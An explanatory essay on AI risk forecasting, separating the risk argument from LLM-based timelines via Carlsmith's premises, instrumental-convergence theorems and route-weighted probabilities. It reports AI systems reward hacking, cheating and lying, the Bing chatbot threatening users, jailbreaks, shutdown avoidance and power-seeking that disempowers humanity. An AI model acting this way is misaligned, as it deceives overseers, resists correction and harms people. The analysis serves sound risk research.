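# How to weigh an AI risk forecast when the argument is general but the dates depend on one approach

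## Why the argument and its dates need separate weights

A forecast of AI risk estimates how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction, and often by when. It combines two separate pieces of reasoning, a risk argument and a timetable. The risk argument is a chain of premises leading from the creation of advanced AI to catastrophe, and it contains no dates. Versions of it are older than modern chatbots, and much of it does not depend on how the AI works. Most published timetables, however, extrapolate the progress of a single approach, the large language model (LLM). Companies train this kind of neural network to predict text from an enormous body of writing, then train it further by rewarding good answers.

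The argument and the timetable rest on different evidence, so a forecaster can lose confidence in one and keep the other. People often fail to separate the two. Some drop the risk argument because language models have disappointed them. Others stop believing that language models will lead to advanced AI, yet keep the dates they based on them.

### Dropping the argument along with the dates

The reaction to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a clear case of the first mistake. The model scored well on benchmarks, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts how technical bugs and a quickly reversed decision to shut off all the older models overshadowed whatever progress it had made. Shortly afterwards David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong".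 ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, added that the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do whatever people can do) was "effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints with approval, is more careful than its slogan. Sacks argued against a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He observed that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising, though he allowed that this could change. These observations are fair evidence against a forecast that one model would quickly pull ahead, but they have little bearing on whether AI more capable than people would be safe whenever it came.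 The post addresses that question only through the hope that many competing models will balance each other's power. Sacks based this hope on models that, by his own account, could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt and check them. A balance among such tools is weak evidence that systems pursuing goals by themselves would also balance each other.

Krishnan's remark is only about dates. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has written a book on the control of AI, told Obsolete that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were possible only within thirty years. Most of the people interviewed had moved their expected dates slightly later in the preceding year but had not changed their view of the danger. They are committed to the cause, so their unchanged view is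 poor evidence that the argument is right, but it is better evidence that the argument doesn't depend on a near date.

In his 2023 Q&A *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that he expected language models to fall short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. He described two kinds of people who share that expectation. Some have a theory of what such AI requires and think language models lack it. Others are unimpressed by present models and calculate that the world will run out of data or computing power before the models improve enough. He argued that neither belief gives much reason to think that transformative AI will go well once somebody builds it by other means.

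Byrnes's best example was the writer Sarah Constantin, who had just published a post explaining why she was not a "doomer". She granted that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making it value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She rejected the claim that this would happen soon and through bigger language models. Byrnes thought she should have picked a different title, because she had accepted the whole risk argument and disputed only the timetable.

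In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin later withdrew the post as written and said she now expected the industry to create full minds sooner or later. Much of the change came from seeing what investors funded. She had assumed that departing from the prevailing approach would be career suicide, and that nobody would pay for AI-trained robots while chatbots were so profitable. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million, and another, Skild, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She concluded that anyone with a halfway credible pitch for a better way of building AI would get the chance to test it. Her old doubt about language models had therefore also depended on a less obvious premise, that no alternative would find backers. She now said she did not know what to expect once AGI exists. Her probability that AGI would arrive had gone up while her confidence about the consequences had gone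 down, and a single number for "AI risk" could not have recorded both changes.

### Keeping the dates without the reason for them

The second mistake is to keep a forecast's dates after giving up the assumption behind them, which is harder to notice because people don't say they are doing it. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), described researchers who readily agree that AI algorithms might change in important ways before superintelligence, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds of AGI by 2030 because a trend in language-model performance crosses some threshold that year. If she later decides that language models will never have the abilities that matter, the crossing point is no longer evidence of when AGI will come. She may still expect AGI soon, but she needs a new reason.

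In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that AGI does need a breakthrough as large as the one behind language models. He estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the best guess for the time until the next such event is the time since the last one. In the law's usual form, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The median wait is then *a* years, with a one-in-four chance of waiting *a*/3 years or less. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, which gives a median of nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For a breakthrough on the scale of modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance within about five.

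Alexander points out that believers in language models expect AGI in roughly three to five years anyway. That is true, but he gets a one-in-four chance of the breakthrough in that period, while the believers expect AGI itself. On his numbers, a forecaster who held even odds for 2030 and then gave up on language models should keep perhaps half of that weight on 2030. AGI would also come only after companies had scaled up the breakthrough, though Alexander expects that step to be quick because the computing power is already in place. He also recommends extrapolating language models regardless, because he expects that companies whose progress stalled would try existing proposals and within months continue from where they had stopped. That could well happen, but it is a separate claim, and a forecaster who relies on it should say so and give it a probability.

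People who forecast dates for AI that isn't based on language models tend to give wide ranges. Byrnes wrote "probably 5–25 years" in *Foom & Doom 1*. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of a company looking for a different method, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years off. Byrnes argued in his 2023 FAQ that ten or twenty years is long enough to invent, refine and scale up a technique that does not exist today, so doubting language models does not justify confidence that such AI is decades away.

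### Improving without arriving

In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction to the FAQ, saying that he stood by its substance but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that he should have said language models may keep getting better at some things while always staying bad at others that are indispensable. He compared them to chess engines, which keep improving but still won't take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats the 2023 version. "Plateau" could still describe how a chess engine would stick at 50% on a test made half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, but he thought his use of the word came from sloppy thinking.

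Sutskever had made almost the same clarification seven months earlier. In the interview he said that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", adding that they would keep improving without becoming the thing that matters. Many listeners took this as a prediction that progress would stop. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported that within days he clarified that improvement from scaling would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical set of predictions from 2025, likewise expects continued progress and doubts that any known line of progress leads to AGI.

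If these sceptics are right, benchmark scores and sales could keep rising after progress has stalled, which would make them misleading indicators. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies might earn "stupendous" revenue even while stalling out. The stall that matters for risk is a failure to gain particular abilities, and a forecaster can detect it only if she has named those abilities beforehand. The sceptical view also becomes harder to refute, because rising scores no longer count against it. Anyone who adopts it should therefore describe something that language models will not do.

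As of December 2026, the current approach has not stalled. Language models are improving fast, and measured progress has sped up. A stall is a contingency to plan for, and the reaction to GPT-5's launch in August 2025 is a good reason to decide early how to respond to one. The botched launch spread the belief that a slowdown was inevitable while, as Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out, capabilities were still advancing quickly.

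### What counts as a different approach

In AI, a paradigm is a family of methods that share a core design and a training recipe. The current one is the large language model with reinforcement learning (training by reward) added. People use the word for changes of very different sizes, so they often seem to agree when they mean different things.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, counts even small changes as paradigm shifts. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, his essay from January 2025, describes a shift whenever the thing that companies are scaling up "changes a bit". His example is from 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models already trained on internet text to reason step by step. A new paradigm in this sense need not delay AI progress. In the same essay, Amodei still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most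 likely in 2026 or 2027.

Byrnes expects a large change in the next paradigm, to a different kind of learning algorithm that resembles the one in the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it could be trained and run at human level on something like one consumer graphics card. If he is right, the curves that relate computing power to performance in language models can't be used to predict when it will arrive.

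Several positions lie between these. One reader's comment under the FAQ pulls apart three claims that people tend to run together:

- The present setup will not reach AGI merely by getting bigger.
- A transformer will not reach it by learning to predict language, though it might with another training objective or other kinds of data.
- A language model built on the transformer will not reach it, though one with a different architecture (the internal layout of the network) or training process might.

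AGI may also turn out not to use deep learning, meaning many-layered neural networks, or to combine it with something else. Astral Codex Ten suggests thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking how recent a common ancestor AGI and today's chatbots will have. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, thinks the field went wrong with language models but that the first AGI may still be deep learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Both say AGI needs a new paradigm, but they may disagree about how much of today's technology would carry over, and that difference could amount to many years.

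### The terms, and what separating them does to the numbers

Five terms are enough to keep the argument and the timetable apart.

- Arrival is the first time AI reaches the capability level that the risk argument needs. If that level is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, a test Byrnes uses for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1*, then software that only keeps the company's accounts is not arrival.
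- A route is one way for arrival to come about: through the current approach, or through a successor, which is whatever gets there if the current approach does not. If a brain-like algorithm reaches the level in 2038 and language models reach it in 2045, arrival came by the successor route.
- A stall is a lasting failure of the current approach to keep gaining the abilities that arrival requires, by criteria the forecaster set in advance. Years of rising exam scores with no gain in running long projects unaided might qualify; one disappointing product would not.
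- A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, such as the chance of arrival by 2040 supposing that language models stall before 2030.
- A cumulative probability is the chance that something has happened by a given date. If it is 10% by 2030 and 30% by 2035, the second figure includes the first, and it can only stay level or rise as the date moves later.

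The probability of catastrophe from arrivals by some date is the probability of arrival by that date multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given such an arrival. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival within ten years, a 90% chance by the end of the century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe given arrival at either date. The risk is then 10% from the next ten years and 18% from the century. If the forecaster loses confidence in language models and lowers the chances of arrival to 25% and 85%, the ten-year risk halves to 5%, while the century's risk falls only to 17%. In this calculation, the first mistake is to lower the 20% as well, although losing confidence in language models gives no reason to change it, and the second is to leave the 50% unchanged.

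The 20% could differ between routes. Byrnes said he would be slightly less worried if language models were enough, because he expects a successor to rely far more on reinforcement learning and thinks this makes AI less safe. One of his readers asked why an unknown algorithm couldn't turn out to be easier to control. A longer wait would also leave more time for safety research. A change of route can therefore raise or lower the risk given arrival. To find out which, a forecaster has to check whether each of the argument's premises is about language models.

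## Sorting the premises by how far they depend on the current approach

A forecaster can test whether a premise depends on language models by replacing the kind of AI she had in mind with a different kind and checking whether her reasons for accepting the premise still hold.

### The replacement test

The procedure has four steps.

1. Write the risk argument as numbered premises, each of which supposes that the earlier ones are true.
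2. Under each premise, write the reasons for believing it.
3. Replace "language model" with another kind of system, in the reasons as well as in the premise.
4. Label the premise. It is general if the reasons survive every replacement. It is class-dependent if they survive only for systems that share some feature, which the label should name. It is specific if they hold for language models alone.

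The test fails if the forecaster ignores her reasons for believing a premise. "Advanced AI will be hard to control" doesn't mention language models, so its wording stays the same if another approach replaces them. But if she believes it because a chatbot threatened its users, her reason may apply only to chatbots.

The replacements should be things that somebody might build. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who doubt language models for different reasons. Some think the structure of these models can never represent the world as people do, while others blame the training. Three replacements cover much of the range:

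- A reinforcement learner that plans. The program MuZero learned its own model of games such as chess and Go and used it to choose moves. Byrnes expects the successor to have more in common with MuZero than with language models.
- A pure imitator, which learns to do what a skilled person would do and never receives a reward for results.
- A collection of specialised programs, none of which plans by itself.

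"Machine learning" is too broad to use as a category. It would include the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, and he argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the differences between kinds of machine learning matter a great deal for safety.

"People will pay for AI that does useful work" is a general premise. "An AI rewarded for results will find ways to collect the reward without doing the work" is class-dependent, because it applies to reinforcement learners but not to pure imitators. "An AI can slip from a helpful character into a hostile one, because it learned both from the same text" is specific to language models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes noticed that much safety discussion had become specific to language models. He doubted that this discussion would stay central for other systems, some of which would need the older discussion of goal-directed agents.

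### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one version of the risk argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT, and it mentions language models mostly as borderline cases. The argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks the third property, because it models only the game.

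The last column of the table applies the replacement test and is not Carlsmith's.

| Premise, supposing the ones above it | Probability | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | General claim, but the date rests partly on trends in machine learning |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | General |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Class: systems that designers select by their performance |
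| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Class: systems that plan towards outcomes |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | General claim, but the probability varies with the hardware the system needs |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | General |

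The six numbers multiply to 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith was unsure of them. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

All six premises are headed "By 2070", but only the first is about timing. The others are about what follows once people can build the systems. Carlsmith wrote that the main arguments don't require the systems to appear in any particular period. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 0.079, so his 5% estimate is a 65% chance that people can build the systems by 2070, multiplied by a risk of about 8% if they can.

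The deadline still somewhat affects the other five premises. If the systems arrived in 2069, the catastrophe would have one year to happen, and Carlsmith noted that later dates would raise his numbers. The 8% is therefore a little low as an estimate of the risk given arrival at any time. However, the extra time for safety research would lower the risk, and he mentions that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it.

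In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not say which premises he had revised, but earlier expected dates can't explain the whole increase. If he had become certain that the systems would arrive by 2070 and left his other numbers unchanged, the product would have risen only to 8%. He must also have become more worried about what happens after the systems arrive, or about scenarios outside the six premises, for which he had originally suggested adding a percentage point or two.

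### Why the premises get these labels

Carlsmith based his 65% on his own view of AI progress and on several outside forecasts. One forecast, from a model that started from the human brain and extrapolated scaling trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% by 2070. Experts surveyed about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave median probabilities above 30% or above 50% for 2066, depending on the wording. When asked instead about the full automation of labour, they gave 3% or 10%. The model's forecast would be weaker evidence if the next approach did not scale like the present one, whereas the survey answers may rest on any assumptions the experts had in mind.

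The case for strong incentives doesn't rely on any architecture. Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning, a powerful way to get results in an unfamiliar setting where an agent can't make many attempts. A company that wants a product designed and sold will want this ability whether it comes from a language model or from something like MuZero. The premise would be weaker if collections of specialised programs replaced the current approach. Much of Carlsmith's 20% doubt comes from the possibility that such collections will do the valuable work without amounting to a planner. He also warns that people have often been wrong when they argued that machines would need an ability for a task because humans use it.

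A collection of programs can turn into a planner, however. In his example, a company automates its chief executive's job with four programs. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's long-term earnings, though no single program does.

The premise about the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its designers intend) combines two problems that differ in how far they depend on the current approach. The first is that designers can usually specify only a proxy for what they want. An AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Carlsmith thinks this problem affects hand-written goals, simple metrics, human ratings and instructions in English, so almost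 any replacement for the current approach would have it too.

The other problem arises when designers search for a system that performs well without controlling what it aims at. Suppose an AI learns to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow. It may have learned to look for green arrows rather than exits, and nobody will know until the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith writes that much of contemporary machine learning works by this kind of search. The problem would therefore remain if the field moved from language models to reinforcement learners, but it would disappear if somebody found a way to write goals directly into a system. He expects full alignment to be hard "especially in a paradigm akin to current machine learning".

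The probability that large-scale damage leads to permanent disempowerment depends on the kind of AI system involved, even though this contest between AI systems and human institutions can be described without naming an architecture. Carlsmith lists computing power among the things a power-seeking system would want, and points out that if a system was expensive to train, improving itself might also be expensive. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large data centres are easy to find. These obstacles would be much weaker if Byrnes is right that the successor could run on a single consumer graphics card.

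### Instrumental convergence and what the theorems prove

Carlsmith expects unintended power-seeking because of instrumental convergence, a thesis popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Someone who accepts this can expect an AI to seek power even if they don't know its final goals, so the risk argument appears not to depend on how the AI is built.

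OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek is a small example. It rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for seeing them, but rewarded neither for touching the blocks and ramps in the environment. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks and to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get over the walls. Carlsmith notes that the experimenters didn't try to discourage this behaviour, so the example doesn't show that it is hard to train away.

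Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. Their setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward for each state. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, counting each later step at a discount γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

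POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for starting in *s*. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards.

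Power in this sense is the value of having options before knowing which one will be best. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move once to another state and settle there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it could settle immediately in any of *n* states, its power would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

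The central proof works by swapping rewards. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors, each the only way into the region behind it. The region behind the right door contains a copy of everything behind the left door, plus something extra. If a reward function makes the left door strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching states on the two sides makes the right door strictly better. Every reward function that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right. So among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to states, at least as many favour the right door, which offers more options, as favour the left.

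Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, it is one of many states where the agent could settle. If four different rewards are assigned at random to four such states, including shutdown, then shutdown gets the best reward a quarter of the time, and the optimal policy avoids it the rest of the time. For a small example of this kind, the original paper proved only that the optimal policy avoids shutdown at least half the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to three quarters, and suggested that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million makes it best to die at once.

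Neural networks play no part in these proofs. The results come from the layout of the environment, so they hold for any kind of agent that behaves optimally. That condition is demanding, and there are other limits:

- The theorems cover finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not like this and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter.
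- The environment must have the right symmetry, with one region containing a copy of another. Irregular chance events can break it.
- "Most" means most ways of dealing out the rewards, with each counting equally. Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The essay *Counting arguments and AI* objects to this general style of reasoning, which would seem to rule out even a phone's autocorrect, because there are far too many possible words to check.
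- Power over an environment is not the same as power over people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

Several philosophers think the remaining result is too weak to support the risk argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger form of the thesis than the theorems or the informal arguments establish. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If so, the thesis is more informative about the systems that matter for the risk argument than about today's systems.

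*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the thesis against the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards certain choices but not bound to make them. It still concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

To predict an AI's behaviour from an incentive, a forecaster needs to know that the AI will respond to it, which depends on training. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim for this reason. Training might teach a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power, even when they would serve its aims. He would regard that as excellent news but finds it a "delicate dance", since the system would have to understand what power could do for it and consistently ignore this. The premise is therefore class-dependent, covering systems that plan towards outcomes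 and whose training has not removed plans to seize power.

### Predicting the endpoint without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the endpoint of AI development is easier to predict than the path. Similarly, a spectator who can't guess the chess engine Stockfish's next move can still be sure that it will beat an amateur. On this view, it doesn't much matter which approach produces superintelligence, or when. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they write that they meant to warn about superintelligence, not language models in particular. They discuss language models because these are what currently works, and because studying them shows how little anyone understands about the minds that companies are growing.

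A forecast that gives an endpoint but no path leaves observers little to check along the way, which is the complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). For the replacement test, it matters more that the prediction may be less general than it looks. The book's thesis is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which excludes some conceivable successors. One argument for the thesis also depends on how the system is trained. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". For example, a successful chess engine protects its queen because doing so helps it win. The reasoning covers anything that learns from its successes, including MuZero, but it doesn't obviously cover a pure imitator, which learns to match what people do whether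 or not they succeed.

The opposing view is that if training decides what a system wants, we can't predict what it will want from a risk argument that leaves out the training. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that "AI" covers a very broad range of algorithms, only some of which might threaten extinction. They argue that even advanced imitators probably wouldn't. If they are right, nobody can usefully estimate the probability that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing which kind of algorithm it is.

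Byrnes agrees that the danger depends on the algorithm, but he thinks every route to superintelligence ends at a dangerous one. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he says an AI that does something impressive must either be searching for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism, or copying skilled people. He thinks consequentialism makes an AI ruthless unless programmers know how to prevent it, and that they don't know how. Copying people doesn't have this effect because most people aren't ruthless.

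He then argues that the danger is the same whether or not language models reach superintelligence. If they go on getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and superintelligence will come from a successor that relies on consequentialism. If somebody does get them to superintelligence, it will be by adding consequentialism.

Readers challenged him on both cases. One commenter argued that people invented writing and science without training data for them, so a good enough imitator of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argued that they could develop new sciences only if something in the box decided which new ideas to keep, and that only a test of whether the ideas work could do that reliably for so long. Over the centuries,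 he argued, such a test would erase whatever the models had learned from people. The commenter responded by imagining capable adults who can remember only the last hour but know how to write. With obsessive note-taking, they might still invent a great deal, and they would keep their human scruples. The commenter also suggested that reinforcement learning applied to an imitator of people might produce an agent that pursues outcomes but has human-like goals.

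Neither side has settled this, and the answer may depend on how capable AI must be to count as having arrived. Byrnes's argument is about AI that can go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge. Carlsmith's systems only need to outperform the best people at some powerful tasks, and a language model that is still largely an imitator might do that. A forecaster who uses Carlsmith's lower threshold can't rely on Byrnes's conclusion that every route is dangerous by default. She should add the premise that every route to arrival passes through systems that search for whatever works, and give it its own probability.

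### How far evidence from language models carries over

Findings about today's systems bear mainly on the premises about alignment and unintended power-seeking. How far a finding applies to the systems that replace them depends on what caused it and whether that cause would still operate. As the replacements become less like the system tested, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the finding is if alignment is hard than if it is easy) moves towards 1, at which point the finding should not change the forecast.

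The best-known reassuring observation is that language models mostly behave decently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, Byrnes expects catastrophe by default but accepts this observation as real evidence about the models of the time. He finds it implausible that their niceness was a front for scheming, because language models learn in training to predict human text and then produce text of that kind. Niceness in people is usually sincere, so niceness copied from people probably is too.

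To show how much of a model's ability comes from this copying, he offers a partly invented example. Before any training, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance rises to 0.1% after it learns to predict text, to 1% after training on human or AI ratings, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Text prediction therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten. But this measure favors imitation, because most of those 47 come from learning to write meaningful prose instead of random characters. The last few of the 49.5 may matter more to whether a model solves a problem honestly or cheats.

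Byrnes expects the reassurance to weaken as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. He sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: decent behaviour that stays decent, decent behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. Training on ratings removes most of the third kind. The first two look the same to raters, so the proportion between them stays as it was in human text, where sincerity is common. Training on checkable results rewards whatever succeeds, which he thinks favours betrayal. So the reassurance mostly carries over to another model trained as in 2025, less to one with far more reinforcement learning, and hardly at all to a brain-like system that never imitated anyone. One of his readers pointed out in 2026 that language models are themselves changing, because the share of reinforcement learning in them keeps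 increasing.

Byrnes reports that the newer "reasoning" models from the same period lied and cheated more than the previous generation. He relies on the accounts of heavy users, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. His explanation is that companies had begun rewarding models for results, and that some early training tasks had bugs that let a model succeed by cheating. Companies can fix the bugs, so that part of the problem may not carry over even to the next language model. The tendency to exploit whatever earns the reward should carry over to any reinforcement learner, though a pure imitator would not acquire it in this way. Two of Carlsmith's examples, both reinforcement learners, are independent evidence that it does carry over. One is the boat that circled for points, and the other is a system trained on human ratings that learned to look as if it was grasping an object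 when it wasn't.

Sorted this way, the alarming findings apply more widely beyond the current approach than the reassuring ones do. That should make a forecaster suspicious, especially if she was already worried. She can check by asking whether alarming findings that look specific to language models also depend on the current approach. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Byrnes cites this as a case of a language model generalising from its training text in an unhuman way. A reinforcement learner that had never imitated text would have no such training to generalise from, so the episode is poor evidence about that kind of system. Jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its rules, are poor evidence about it too.

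Evidence about people carries over to a new approach better than evidence about machines. Carlsmith expects weak systems to give warnings, such as lying to their operators or taking resources without permission, before strong ones can do serious damage. How companies and governments respond to such warnings from language models is evidence of how they would respond to warnings from a successor, because many of the same organisations would be deciding under similar commercial pressure. This evidence bears on his premises about large-scale damage and disempowerment, and it would keep most of its weight if the technology changed.

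## Giving each route to advanced AI its own probability and dates

Carlsmith gave a single estimate for timing, a 65% chance that people could build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. It doesn't show how much of that chance rests on language models. A forecaster who splits the estimate by route can see which part of her forecast would change if one approach made less progress than she expected.

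### The formula

The probability of catastrophe from arrivals by year *t* is

P(*t*) = Σ *w* × *F*(*t*) × *h*

For each route, *w* is the route weight, the probability that this route is the first to reach arrival. *F*(*t*) is the probability that arrival has happened by year *t* if this route is first. The last factor, *h*, is the risk given arrival by this route. Σ means that the forecaster calculates the product for every route and adds the results. She can add them because only one route can be first.

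The successor's dates in *F*(*t*) apply only to futures in which language models have not reached arrival first, a condition that is easy to forget. The dates therefore tend to be late. Suppose she thinks somebody could finish a brain-like algorithm in 2031, but also expects language models to reach arrival in 2029. The algorithm would then come second, so 2031 doesn't belong among the successor's dates.

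### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. "By 2032" means by the end of that year.

| Route | Weight | Arrival by 2032 | Arrival by 2040 | Arrival by 2100 | Risk given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current approach | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Successor | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Neither before 2100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The probability of arrival by each date is then:

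- by 2032, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.525
- by 2040, 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.735
- by 2100, 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.9

Multiplying by 0.2 gives a near-term risk of 0.105 and a century risk of 0.18.

The successor's 1.0 by 2100 follows from how the table divides up the possibilities, though it looks overconfident. A successor that arrived in 2110 would fall under "neither before 2100", as would a lasting ban on the technology or a discovery that AGI is much harder than anyone thought. The current approach's 1.0 by 2040, however, is an assumption, because it rules out language models that keep improving and reach AGI in 2045.

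Almost all of the near-term risk of 0.105 comes from language models, which contribute 0.096, while the successor contributes 0.009. Over the century, language models contribute 0.12 and the successor 0.06, a third of the total. If the forecaster shares Byrnes's view that a successor would be more dangerous and raises the risk from its arrival to 0.3, the near-term risk rises only to about 0.11, but the century risk rises from 0.18 to 0.21.

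### Where route weights come from

Few people have published probabilities for each route to advanced AI, and most who have did so in passing. The most useful estimate comes from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) and replied at length to *Foom & Doom 1*. He thought that if AGI came before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that language models would have "basically scaled to AGI". He counted reinforcement learning on practical tasks as part of this route, so long as the training started from a language model. He said he hadn't considered the 65% figure very carefully, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

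He used AGI to mean AI that could fully automate AI research and development. He guessed only about 30% for superintelligence, and felt more confused about it. A forecaster therefore needs to check which of these levels her own risk argument depends on before using his 65%.

The condition about 2035 matters even more. An approach that nobody has invented yet has little chance of arriving by then, so language models will account for a larger share of early arrivals than of all arrivals. In the worked example, drawing straight lines between the table's dates gives the current approach 0.85 by the end of 2034 and the successor 0.225. Language models then account for 0.51 out of 0.5775, or 88% of arrivals before 2035. The example's 0.6 therefore implies much more confidence in language models than Greenblatt's 65%, even though it looks lower, and the resulting 88% is close to the highest figure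 he could imagine holding. Matching his 65% with the same dates would require weights of about 0.3 for the current approach and 0.6 for the successor.

Progress has sped up since he wrote that in June 2025, which is a reason to choose a higher figure than his. Whether it justifies 88% is a matter of judgement.

Other published weights are lower. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), gave about a 20% chance that language models scale to a transformative technology, without specifying a date. Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", but added that he could be wrong. The next table applies these views to the example, keeping its dates, its risk given arrival and the 0.1 probability for neither route.

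| Weight on the current approach | Weight on a successor | Arrival by 2032 | Near-term risk | Century risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
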